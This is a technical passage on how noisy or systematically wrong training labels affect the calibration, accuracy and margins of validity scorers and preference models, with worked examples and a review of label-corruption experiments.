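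Preference models avoid the threshold shift. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study label errors whose rate depends on whether the first or second text is better. They prove that training on such pairs is equivalent to training with uniform noise at the average error rate, because swapping the two texts also swaps the label. In their example, the first text is better in 80% of pairs and those labels are all correct, while half of the remaining labels are wrong, which is equivalent to uniform noise of 10%. The result assumes that the error rate doesn't otherwise depend on the texts, so it doesn't cover quirks.

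They also prove that reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model improves that model whenever the scores rank all outputs correctly. Smaller margins therefore weaken the improvement but don't prevent it. With a penalty weight of 1, training multiplies the odds of the valid argument against the invalid one by 19 if the margin is 2.94, and by about 6 if it is 1.82.

The swap rate is usually much lower than the error rate of the labels. Suppose a developer pairs random "valid" texts with random "invalid" ones, and 4% of the "valid" labels and 12% of the "invalid" ones are wrong. A pair is in the wrong order only if both labels are wrong, which happens in about 0.5% of pairs. In about 15% of pairs, exactly one label is wrong, so both texts are valid or both are invalid, and the scorer learns an arbitrary preference. Pairs built from the same formula pattern are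 riskier because one quirk can make both labels wrong, as it did in the alarm and door example.

### How to measure calibration

A scorer is calibrated if about 80% of the arguments it scores at 0.8 are valid, and the same holds for every other score. To check this, a developer sorts held-out arguments into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compares each bin's average score with its share of valid arguments. A reliability diagram plots each bin's share against its average score. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, and points above it mean the scores are too low.

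Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share valid in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of arguments in the bin and n is the total. ECE doesn't depend on the direction of the error, so scores that are too high give the same ECE as scores that are too low by the same amount.

Both measures can be badly misleading if the held-out labels have the same errors as the training labels. Suppose a scorer perfectly fits labels with ρv = 0.30 and ρi = 0.02, and a developer tests it on 1,000 new arguments from the same pipeline.

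| Arguments | Truly valid | Labeled "valid" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | 8.8% | 0.088 |
| 200 | 50% | 36% | 0.360 |
| 400 | 90% | 63.2% | 0.632 |

The scores match the labels exactly, so the measured ECE is 0. Against the truth, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.012 + 0.2 × 0.14 + 0.4 × 0.268 = 0.14. A scorer that output the true probabilities would have a measured ECE of 0.14 on the same labels, so a developer choosing by measured ECE would choose the miscalibrated scorer instead.

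Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that collecting more examples doesn't remove this bias, and that a majority vote among annotators doesn't generally do so either. They correct it by replacing each label, written as 1 or 0, with (label − ρi)/(1 − ρv − ρi) before computing the ECE. In the bottom row of the table, the average corrected label is (0.632 − 0.02)/0.68 = 0.9, the true share.

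Hanada and Futami estimated the error rates from annotators' disagreements, and even so, in simulations with three annotators and 8,000 examples, the corrected ECE differed from the true ECE by only 0.4 to 1.3 points on average. Estimating the rates this way requires annotators who make mistakes independently. Two provers that check the same formula don't, because a bad translation makes both wrong. For validity data, the error rates should come from an audit, and the correction will still fail if the rates vary with the text. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a related measure for uniform noise that needs only the average error rate within each bin, which is much easier to estimate than whether each label is wrong.

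### Noisy training labels make a classifier underconfident

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested how label noise affects calibration in a model that picks among named options, such as the departments that could handle a support ticket. They replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with random wrong options and left the 1,065 test labels unchanged. Confidence here means the probability that the model gives to its chosen option. The second column is derived from the accuracies they report.

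| Labels replaced | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |

The drop in confidence is close to what the formula predicts. Multiplying the clean model's 93.5% by the share of labels left intact gives 84%, 75% and 56%, only 2 to 4 points above the measured values. (This ignores the small chance that a replaced label lands on the model's chosen option.)

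The model trained with 10% label noise has a slightly lower ECE than the clean model, but it is underconfident, while the clean model is overconfident. A developer who watched only the ECE would miss this change, so it's worth also reporting the average score minus the share of valid arguments.

Khan and Misri ran each noise level only once. Their training program ends by adjusting the model's confidence using examples from the same corrupted data, so this adjustment may cause some of the underconfidence. Their task is also easier to label than argument validity, and random wrong options are much less regular than translation quirks.

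### What recalibration on a clean set can repair

Recalibration leaves the scorer as it is and converts its scores into better probabilities, using a held-out set with trusted labels. The common methods differ in how flexible they are:

- Temperature scaling converts a score s into log(s/(1 − s)), divides that by a constant, and converts the result back.
- Platt scaling also adds a constant, so it can shift the scores up or down.
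- Isotonic regression fits any curve that never decreases.
- Fixed-bin recalibration replaces each score with the share of valid arguments in its bin.

For uniform noise, temperature scaling may be enough. It can't repair a shifted threshold, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the constant. When ρv = 0.30 and ρi = 0.02, a score of 0.36 has to become 0.5. Platt scaling can do that, but no choice of its two constants also turns both 0.088 into 0.1 and 0.632 into 0.9. Solving the noise formula for η repairs the scores exactly, and the two more flexible methods can approximate that repair from clean labels without the error rates.

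The labels in the recalibration set have to be clean. Hanada and Futami trained classifiers on the original labels of four tabular datasets, then recalibrated them with labels from simulated annotators who made mistakes. The table gives the ECE against the original labels, in percentage points.

| Dataset and method | Before | Noisy labels | Noise-corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, temperature | 6.58 | 12.22 | 3.00 |
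| ACSIncome, Platt | 6.58 | 12.31 | 2.35 |
| ACSIncome, fixed-bin | 6.58 | 9.17 | 0.80 |
| MEPS, temperature | 10.65 | 19.12 | 12.09 |
| MEPS, fixed-bin | 10.65 | 10.56 | 2.39 |

Recalibrating on noisy labels nearly doubled the error of temperature scaling on both datasets. Even with corrected labels, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse on MEPS, while the fixed-bin method worked well. Hanada and Futami found the same problem with real human mistakes in labeling photographs of animals and vehicles. Recalibrating on the annotators' average answers reduced the ECE measured against those answers but increased it against the reference labels.

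*LWCal* (2026) also reports that Platt scaling and isotonic regression can be unreliable when the calibration labels are corrupted. Its remedy gives less weight to labels that disagree with the model's score. That makes sense for random mistakes, but if a scorer has learned a quirk, its scores will disagree with the correct labels on exactly the arguments it gets wrong, so the remedy will give those correct labels less weight.

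A clean set also has to be fairly large. With 300 arguments spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated scorer would have a measured ECE of about 6 points by chance. With 3,000 arguments, this falls to about 2 points. A developer with only a few hundred clean arguments should use fewer bins or choose Platt scaling, which fits only two constants.

If a scorer ranks invalid arguments of one type above valid ones, recalibration can't correct their order, however much clean data it uses. Suppose a clean set of 1,000 arguments includes 50 with the "if" pattern from the alarm sentence. The scorer gives 0.2 to the 25 valid ones and 0.8 to the 25 invalid ones.

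| Score | Other arguments | "If" pattern | Valid overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 475, of which 400 valid | 25, none valid | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| 0.2 | 475, of which 75 valid | 25, all valid | 100 of 500 (20%) |

The scorer gets every argument of this type wrong, but its overall ECE is exactly 0, so recalibration would change nothing. Any conversion that uses only the score treats all arguments scored 0.8 alike. A developer who measured calibration separately for the "if" pattern would see a gap of 80 points in both bins.

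Recalibrating that pattern separately with the usual methods wouldn't help. Isotonic regression would give all 50 arguments a score of 0.5, since it can't fit a decreasing curve. A developer could reverse the scores by hand, but only if the whole pattern was scored backwards. If only some wordings were, a valid and an invalid argument could have the same score, and the developer would have to correct the labels and retrain.

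### Limited data and memorization

The noise formula describes a scorer with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit any pattern in its labels. With limited data, noise does more damage. If 90% of the texts in a group are valid, estimating that share from labels with ρv = 0.30 and ρi = 0.02 takes about 5.6 times as many examples as estimating it equally precisely from clean labels, even if the developer knows the error rates exactly.

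Menon and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from nines after mislabeling some of the images, most often those near the boundary between the two digits. Each image had less than a one-half chance of being mislabeled, so in theory the best classifier was unchanged. But a linear model's accuracy on clean test labels fell from 99.4% with almost no wrong labels to 89.9% with 27% wrong and 62% with 44% wrong. A method suited to this kind of noise reached 92.4% with 27% wrong and 65% with 44% wrong.

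A scorer that can't fit every type of argument at once will tend to fit the accurately labeled types at the expense of the others. For linear scorers with one simple loss, Menon and colleagues show that label errors multiply each text's influence on training by 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the probability that the text's label is wrong. A text with a 40% chance of being mislabeled therefore has a fifth of its normal influence.

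A large neural network may have the opposite problem, because it can memorize its training examples. If each text appears only once, the network can bring its training loss close to zero by giving each text a score near 1 or 0 to match its label, even if the label is wrong. It then no longer outputs the average of conflicting labels, as the formula assumes it does. The margins of a preference model can similarly keep growing, because once the model ranks every training pair as labeled, multiplying all its scores by 2 lowers the loss again. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for preferences with several grades, and adds a penalty on large values to prevent this growth.

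Long training on little data can harm calibration even without wrong labels. Khan and Misri trained their model on 143 clean examples, first with 12 updates and then with about 160, the number they used for the full dataset. The ECE rose from 6.7% to 20.6%, while accuracy improved by 1.9 points. On 564 examples, the ECE rose from 5.3% to 13.1%. They used a single random seed, but the increases are large. If the extra training makes a scorer overconfident while label noise makes it underconfident, the two errors can partly cancel, so a scorer with both problems could still have a low ECE.

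A scorer can learn quirks without memorizing individual examples, unlike scattered mistakes. For example, "Treat 'A if B' as 'if A, then B'" is a simple rule that fits many training labels. Stopping training early may prevent the scorer from memorizing scattered mistakes, but it could easily learn a rule like this before then. More data from the same pipeline would reinforce the rule.

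## Corrupting labels on purpose to measure the damage

It's hard to predict how far a real scorer will depart from the noise formula, but a developer can measure the damage by adding wrong labels to a clean dataset, training a scorer on it, and comparing that scorer with one trained on the original labels. Researchers have done this with preference models and with classifiers of everyday entailment.

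### Designing the experiment

To measure the damage from wrong labels, you can start with arguments whose labels people have checked. You then make copies in which 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the labels are wrong, and train a scorer on each copy with the same starting model, number of examples, number of training steps and settings. You test every scorer on the same held-out arguments, with checked labels. The whole experiment should be repeated with at least five random seeds, and the seed should also determine which labels to flip.

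The stated noise rate can differ from the real one. SNLI is a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neither. *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (2023) reports that shuffling 10% of SNLI's labels made only 6.67% of all its labels wrong, because the other shuffled labels came out the same as before. With two equally common labels, a random redraw would leave about half of the redrawn labels unchanged. Flipping a two-way label always makes it wrong, but the changed labels are still worth counting.

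The test set has to be large enough to detect a small drop in accuracy. Suppose two scorers are tested on the same n arguments, and exactly one of them is right on a fraction d of those arguments. The difference between their accuracies then has a standard error of about √(d/n). With d = 10%, that is 1.8 percentage points for 300 arguments and 1 point for 1,000.

A copy with 30% wrong labels also has 30% fewer right ones, so the developer should train another scorer with those examples deleted instead of flipped. The difference in accuracy between the two scorers is the harm done by the wrong labels themselves. The copy with 50% flipped labels serves as a check. Its labels contain no information about validity, so a scorer trained on it should be right about half the time on a balanced test set. If it does better, either the starting model could already judge validity to some extent, or the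 developer used the test labels to choose among training runs.

### Swapped preferences in a large set of conversations

In a "choice blindness" experiment, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 annotators to justify which reply they preferred, but sometimes showed them the one they had rejected. They failed to report the switch 91% of the time. To see what such errors would do to a preference model, Wu used HH-RLHF, a dataset with 160,800 training pairs of AI replies in which people marked the reply they preferred, and swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs.

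Wu trained two models for one pass through the data: DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters, five seeds) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters, three seeds). The test set was 8,552 pairs with their original labels. According to a curve fitted to the results, the average margin between the preferred and rejected replies fell by half when 16.3% of the training labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

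The second figure is higher than the noise formula allows. Under that formula, swapping a share s of the pairs leaves at most 1 − 2s of any margin, so at least half the margin should be gone when 25% of the pairs are swapped. Gemma's figure depends heavily on the fitted curve, since Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%. One pass through the data may also have been too little for either model to reach its best fit. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but two models are weak evidence for that.

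DeBERTa's accuracy fell much more slowly than its margin. Accuracy dropped by 0.9 points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With half the labels swapped, it had dropped by 17.4 points to chance (50%), so the model trained on clean labels must have been right on only about 67% of the test pairs.

Wu concludes that accuracy understates the damage, which is partly right. At 10% swaps, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean model, but accuracy barely moved because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong while 5% went from wrong to right. Uniform noise should shrink margins without changing the order, so theory predicts a small drop in accuracy but not these reversals. Some of them would happen without any corruption, since two clean models with different seeds also disagree on some pairs. A developer should measure that disagreement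 before attributing the reversals to the wrong labels.

The standard error for that comparison is about 0.36 points, so a drop of 0.9 points is detectable, though not reliably. Wu compared single models using a test based on the pairs that only one of them got right, and the test detected the 10% corruption 64% of the time. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error would be 1.1 points and the drop would usually go unnoticed.

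Wu infers that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF's original labels were already wrong, because researchers agreed with its annotators on only about 63% of pairs. The true share may be higher. If two equally accurate people make independent mistakes and agree 63% of the time, each is wrong about 25% of the time, although many disagreements about chat replies are matters of taste rather than mistakes. If 12.5% of the labels were already wrong, swapping 16.3% of all labels would bring the share of wrong labels to about 25%.

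The test labels have the same problem, which makes every measured drop smaller than the true one. With 10% of labels swapped, the true drop would be 1.2 points if 12.5% of the test labels are wrong, and 1.8 points if 25% are.

### Longer replies and harder pairs

As the noise increased, DeBERTa's scores depended more on reply length. Wu reports that the correlation rose from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.39 at 50% swaps, but the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% swaps and then fell to 0.15 at 50%.

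Labels swapped at 50% contain no information, even about length, so the dependence on length (a rank correlation of 0.39) probably came from the starting model. For a validity scorer, the equivalent check would correlate its scores with argument length, the number of premises and the number of negations at each noise level.

Wu also corrupted 30% of the pairs in two selective ways, by swapping either those with the largest margins ("easy" pairs) or those with the smallest ("hard" pairs). Swapping the hard pairs almost destroyed the average margin in both models, while swapping the easy ones left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, the share of test pairs ranked differently from the clean model was:

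| Training pairs swapped | Ranked differently |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
| The easiest 30% | 23% |
| The hardest 30% | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

The same overall error rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm. But it is surprising that swapping labels on hard pairs does more damage than swapping them on easy ones. If people are split 55 to 45 over a pair, swapping its label changes little, whereas swapping the label on a pair with a 95 to 5 split teaches the model the opposite of a clear preference. Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute more to what the model learns. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why tens of thousands of reversed clear preferences affected the model so little. Someone should repeat the experiment with validity labels, where difficulty and correctness are easier to separate, before anyone assumes that errors on hard arguments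 are the most harmful.

### Choosing the best of several replies

Developers often use a scorer to pick the best of several outputs, which is called best-of-N selection. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 replies with another model, Gemma-3n-E4B, and used each preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. A "gold" judge then scored the selected replies. With clean labels, selection improved the gold score by 0.335. The improvement shrank as the noise increased, and with 50% of the labels swapped, selection was essentially no better than picking at random.

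The gradual loss confirms that noise changed the order of the scores as well as compressing them, because compression alone would have left each model picking the same replies.

However, the gold judge was Wu's own preference model trained on the uncorrupted labels, so the experiment measures how far the corrupted models drifted from the clean one, not how much worse the replies became for people. Any fault the clean model learned from HH-RLHF, such as scoring longer replies higher, counts as quality.

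Wu also notes that every corrupted model gave higher scores as N grew, even the one trained on 50% swaps. This had to happen, because the highest score among 64 replies can't be lower than the highest among the first 32. A rising score from the scorer itself is therefore never evidence that selection works. For validity, a better test is to have people trained in logic check the selected arguments and report the share that are valid.

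### Two more optimistic results

Afsharrad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, in which annotators rated how much better one reply was than another on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. They corrupted the ratings with either "random" noise, which replaced a rating with one drawn at random from the seven levels, or "shift" noise, which moved it one level up or down. They then tested the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two sets of reply pairs in which the better reply is known. The table gives average accuracy.

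| Ratings corrupted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, random | RewardBench, shift | RM-Bench, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% | 82.8% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 82.9% | 66.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% | 80.8% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% | 84.6% | 64.7% |

They conclude that their method tolerates both kinds of noise well. Shift noise seems to do no harm even when it affects every rating, which they credit to the method's ability to learn the boundaries between levels. A simpler reason to expect this result is that moving a rating by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Validity labels have only two values, so every error reverses the label, and the shift result doesn't apply to them.

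The shift results also suggest how much accuracy varies by chance. Their RewardBench accuracy ranges from 80.8% to 84.6% with no clear trend, so the 3.9-point drop at 25% random noise could be partly due to chance. Accuracy in individual categories varies more. The model trained entirely on random ratings still scored 66.8% on RewardBench's reasoning category, well above random guessing. It can't have learned this from the ratings, so some of those pairs must be easy to get right for reasons other than the quality of the reasoning.

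Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) report in *PaTaRM* that some noise can help. PaTaRM is a language model that writes grading criteria for a reply and then scores the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards it for scoring preferred replies above the average for rejected ones, and rejected replies below the average for preferred ones. When Jian and colleagues flipped 10% to 20% of the preferences, PaTaRM's best RewardBench accuracy was higher than with clean labels, while an ordinary preference model's steadily declined. They suggest that mild noise stops the model from relying on superficial shortcuts.

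Their evidence for this is weak. The best accuracy in a training run is the highest of several measurements on the benchmark itself, so a run that fluctuates more can have a higher peak without being better. They also trained a generative model that compares two replies directly. With 20% of the labels flipped, it was 2.1 points behind the clean version after 64 training steps but 0.7 points ahead after 160. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The noise clearly slowed learning, but the 0.7-point gain could be chance. The estimated damage also depends on when training stops, so a developer should compare scorers throughout training.

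With 50% of labels flipped, the ordinary preference model and the model that compares replies directly both fell to chance. PaTaRM lost accuracy, then recovered part of it. Since the labels carried no information about which replies were better, it must have drawn on knowledge it already had. Jian and colleagues likewise point to what it retained from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. That recovery could be useful if the starting model already judges validity well, but it doesn't mean the model can learn validity from such labels.

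### Why the conclusions differ

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "25% noise". In HelpSteer2, randomly redrawing a nonzero rating reverses its direction with probability 3/7 and makes it a tie with probability 1/7, so corrupting 25% of such ratings reverses only about 11% of them. The next table puts the experiments on the same scale. For Afsharrad and colleagues, it lists the change on RewardBench first, then on RM-Bench.

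| Experiment | Stated noise | Preferences reversed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, DeBERTa | 10% | 10% | −0.9 |
| Wu, DeBERTa | 30% | 30% | −4.5 |
| Wu, DeBERTa | 50% | 50% | −17.4 |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, shift | 100% | 0% | +0.3, −0.7 |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, random | 25% | about 11% | −3.9, +0.1 |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, random | 75% | about 32% | −12.1, −5.7 |
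| Jian and colleagues, direct comparison | 20% | 20% | +0.7 |
| Jian and colleagues, direct comparison | 50% | 50% | −36.7 |

On this scale the results are fairly consistent. Reversing 10% or 20% of preferences lowers accuracy by at most a few points, reversing 30% lowers it noticeably more, and reversing 50% leaves nothing to learn. Wu's summary sounds more pessimistic mainly because it emphasizes the margin, which shrinks much sooner than accuracy. The drops at 50% differ because a model that starts at 87% accuracy loses more points in falling to chance than one that starts at 67%.

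A validity scorer with high clean accuracy would probably resemble the 87% model in this respect. Its margins may also shrink faster than DeBERTa's did, because label noise reduces large margins the most.

### Wrong labels in entailment data

Entailment classifiers are closer to validity scorers than chat preference models are. They judge whether a conclusion follows from a premise, but their standard is what an ordinary reader would infer, which is looser than logical validity.

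In *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020) flipped labels in RTE, a set of about 2,500 training examples labeled "entailment" or "not entailment". They tested on the original labels and reported the median of five seeds. InferSent is an older and smaller network than RoBERTa. GenNLI, their own model, estimates how likely the conclusion's wording is under each label.

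| Labels flipped | RoBERTa | InferSent | GenNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.7% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| 10% | 76.2% | 54.5% | 59.6% |
| 30% | 63.5% | 50.9% | 59.9% |
| 50% | 52.0% | 50.4% | 58.8% |

RoBERTa's apparent gain at 10% corruption could easily be chance, because the test set has only 277 examples and the standard error is about 2.6 points. The 11-point loss at 30% is real. It is more than twice the drop Wu found at the same rate, probably in part because RTE is so small. A hand-checked validity dataset is likely to be small too.

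GenNLI's 58.8% accuracy with half the training labels flipped may overstate its robustness. Because RTE has no public test labels, Ding and colleagues used the same examples to choose the best version of the model and to report its accuracy. Choosing among versions this way can raise accuracy above chance even if the training labels are useless.

They also trained RoBERTa on smaller clean sets, which allows a rough version of the deletion test. It reached 59.6% with 500 examples per class and 67.8% with 1,000. Deleting 30% of the full dataset would leave about 870 per class, and linear interpolation between those two results gives about 66%. That is only slightly better than the 63.5% with flipped labels, so most of the loss may have come from having fewer correct labels, though the test set is too small to be sure.

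Realistic errors can do less damage than this or much more. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) trained BERT on SNLI with wrong labels based on disagreement between annotators. The approach comes from *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), which produced most of its SNLI errors by using the minority's label for pairs on which five people had split three to two. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 84.8% with 10% noise, 83.8% with 20% and 82.0% with 30%. Agro and Aldarmaki note that many of these pairs were ambiguous, so some of the "wrong" labels may be defensible. SNLI is also more than a hundred times the size of RTE.

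They found far more damage in two sets of news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, where simple rules had assigned the topics. One rule put a headline under "Africa" if it matched an entry in a list of African countries and capitals.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Trained on clean labels | Trained on rule-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | 33% | 76.2% | 64.7% |
| Hausa | 50% | 82.7% | 47.0% |

Of the errors in all the experiments, these are the most like translation quirks, because particular words trigger them and a model can learn the faulty rule. But the headline sets have only 1,340 and 2,045 training examples, and Agro and Aldarmaki did not also train on the same headlines with an equal number of random errors. The larger drops could therefore come from the type of error, the small datasets or both.

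*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) describes an experiment that, like a mistranslation, changed the text but not the label. It added noise to the words in SNLI training examples that people had marked as the reason for the label. At a noise level of 10%, BERT's accuracy fell from 90% to 87.1% on similar examples and from 74.1% to 66.4% on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs from other kinds of writing. Noise in the unmarked words lowered accuracy on MNLI almost as much, so much of the damage may come from garbled text in general. Still, a developer who tests only on text like the training data could miss most of the loss.

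### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares translation errors with random flips at the same overall rate. This comparison would be fairly easy with arguments generated from formulas, because the developer can keep every text the same and change only the formula that the prover checks.

1. Generate formulas, turn them into text with templates whose logic people have checked, and label them with a prover. Have people check a sample of the final arguments as well.
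2. Audit a real verbalizer to find its quirks and how often each one occurs.
3. For each affected text, work out which formula the faulty verbalizer would have started from. For example, a verbalizer that reverses conditionals would have written "The alarm sounds if the door is locked" for the rule that the door is locked whenever the alarm sounds.
4. Run the prover on that formula and attach its verdict to the unchanged text.
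5. Count the wrong labels among valid and invalid arguments. In another copy of the clean data, flip the same number of each at random.
6. Train scorers on both copies and test them on clean labels, overall and for each affected pattern.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 arguments contain a conditional whose reversal changes the verdict, and the verbalizer reverses 80% of them. Then 800 labels, or 8%, are wrong. A scorer that fitted these labels perfectly would get all 1,000 arguments wrong and score 90% on a clean test set with the same mix. If the 800 flips were random, the ideal scorer would still be right about every argument. If the verbalizer reversed only 40% of the conditionals, most labels for the pattern would be correct, and the ideal scorer would again make no mistakes.

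The rate to vary is therefore how often the quirk occurs within its pattern. In theory, accuracy on the pattern falls from 100% to 0% as this rate passes 50%. A real scorer's accuracy will probably fall more gradually. Varying this rate can also reveal two outcomes that random flipping would not. A pretrained model that already handles "if" correctly may continue to do so despite the faulty labels, or it may learn the reversal and extend it to phrases like "provided that", which the quirk never affected.

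An experiment could test quirk rates of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, each with a matching set of random flips, plus one clean condition. With five seeds per condition, this would take 55 training runs, close to the 56 models Wu trained. The test set should include extra arguments with the affected pattern. A random sample of 1,000 arguments would contain only about 100 of them, so accuracy on that pattern could have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

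## Testing whether the scorer has learned translation quirks

A scorer can learn a translation quirk as a general rule, which it can't do with random label flips. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 arguments, and the verdict in 4,000 of them depends on an "if" in the middle of a sentence, as in "The alarm sounds if the door is locked". The verbalizer reversed the conditional in 2,600 of these, so their labels are wrong for the text. All the other labels are right. Only 2.6% of the dataset's labels are wrong, but 65% are wrong among arguments that depend on a mid-sentence "if".

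The wording doesn't distinguish the 2,600 arguments from the other 1,400. A scorer that fits the label frequencies therefore assigns a probability of 0.35 to the right answer for each of the 4,000 arguments, so it gets them all wrong.

### Why noisy validation picks the wrong scorer

Suppose a developer compares this scorer with one that reads "if" correctly, and both are right about everything else.

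| Scorer | Held-out data with the same noise | Clean held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned the reversal | 98.6% | 96% |
| Reads "if" correctly | 97.4% | 100% |

Both scorers match the labels on the 96% of arguments outside the group. Inside the group, the scorer with the reversed reading matches 65% of the noisy labels, which adds 2.6 points to its overall agreement, while the scorer with the correct reading matches 35%, which adds 1.4. A developer who relies on noisy validation data will therefore choose the scorer with the reversed reading.

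More validation data makes the developer more likely to pick the wrong scorer. The two scorers disagree on 4% of arguments, so the gap of 1.2 points has a standard error of about 0.6 points with 1,000 held-out arguments and 0.2 points with 10,000. The developer might pick the right scorer by luck with 1,000 arguments, but is very unlikely to with 10,000.

Memorization doesn't much change which interpretation of "if" training favors. A large network can fit every training label by interpreting "if" correctly and memorizing 2,600 exceptions, or by reversing it and memorizing only 1,400.

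### What entailment models learned in place of inference

A pretrained model may resist the reversal, but older work on entailment suggests that a developer shouldn't count on this. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested four models trained on MNLI for three faulty rules. The broadest is that a premise entails any sentence made from its words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". The second limits this to unbroken strings of words from the premise, and the third to complete grammatical units such as clauses.

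The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The faulty rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. All four models did well on MNLI, but where the rules failed, the models' accuracy was mostly below 10%, when guessing would have given 50%. Crowdworkers were right about 77% of the pairs where the rules fail and 75% of those where they work, so the difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain the models' low accuracy.

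BERT was the strongest of the four models and had probably learned to tell subjects from objects before it was trained on MNLI. It still labeled every subject-object swap as an entailment, such as from "The doctor saw the lawyer" to "The lawyer saw the doctor." McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. MNLI has 2,158 examples that support the broadest rule and 261 that contradict it, and 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the conclusion, so a model could treat those 133 as a special case and keep the rule.

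The reversal has weaker support in the 100,000 arguments, at 65% compared with 89% for the word-overlap rule. But the 1,400 correct arguments could lose their force in the same way if they had something in common, such as a topic the verbalizer happened to handle well.

### Changing one connective

The most direct test uses minimal pairs, which are arguments that differ in one word and have opposite labels. Replacing "if" with "only if" in the alarm sentence makes a valid argument from it invalid and an invalid one valid. One pair isn't enough, because different faults can produce the same scores on it. The table shows the verdicts that a correct scorer and three faulty ones would give on two pairs.

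| Premise and argument | Correct | Reverses "A if B" | Overlooks "only" | Reads both as "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds **if** the door is locked. The door is locked, so the alarm sounds. | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| The alarm sounds **only if** the door is locked. The door is locked, so the alarm sounds. | invalid | invalid | valid | valid |
| The alarm sounds **if** the door is locked. The alarm sounds, so the door is locked. | invalid | valid | invalid | valid |
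| The alarm sounds **only if** the door is locked. The alarm sounds, so the door is locked. | valid | valid | invalid | valid |

All three faulty scorers get exactly two of the four right, so a developer has to look at which two to identify the fault. The developer should also try "If the door is locked, the alarm sounds". If the scorer handles that sentence correctly but reverses the version with "if" in the middle, the fault depends on word order, which suggests that it comes from the verbalizer. If the scorer reverses both, it may be bad at conditionals in general.

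The same test needs many different subjects, because a scorer may rely on background facts, such as that alarms seldom lock doors. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) avoids such clues by using new random strings as predicates in every problem. It also makes provable problems unprovable by corrupting a randomly chosen axiom, so that the axiom's position is not a clue. These controls remove clues that the generator would create, but a verbalizer can still reverse a sentence about nonsense words.

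Passing the pairs doesn't prove that the scorer reasons correctly. *COCOLogic-V2* (2026), which tests logical rules on photographs, found that models had high overall accuracy but failed on hard negative examples. It also warns that a model could do well on these examples without applying the rule, such as by looking for water when the rule is "Surf Trip".

### The same formula in other words

Another test is to have people, or a different system, put formulas from the training pipeline into words. The obvious check, whether the scores stay the same, gives the opposite of the correct result for a reversed conditional.

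In the original alarm and door argument, the reversed rule makes the pipeline's text valid, although its label is "invalid". A person would word the rule correctly, as "If the alarm sounds, the door is locked", which makes the text invalid. A scorer that has learned the quirk scores both texts as invalid, so it looks stable, while a correct scorer scores only the second as invalid. The developer therefore has to check the label of each new text, instead of assuming that the formula's label applies, and compare accuracy.

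Low accuracy on the pipeline's wording but high accuracy on the human wording suggests that the scorer has learned a quirk. The opposite result suggests that it depends on the pipeline's style. If accuracy is low on both, the scorer may be weak on that kind of logic, or the quirk may have spread to other phrases. A second language model is a cheaper source of new wording than people, but it may share the first one's quirks. When Thatikonda and colleagues trained models to translate sentences into formulas, they addressed a similar risk by mixing human-written data into their GPT-4o translations, so that the models wouldn't overfit to patterns peculiar to GPT-4o.

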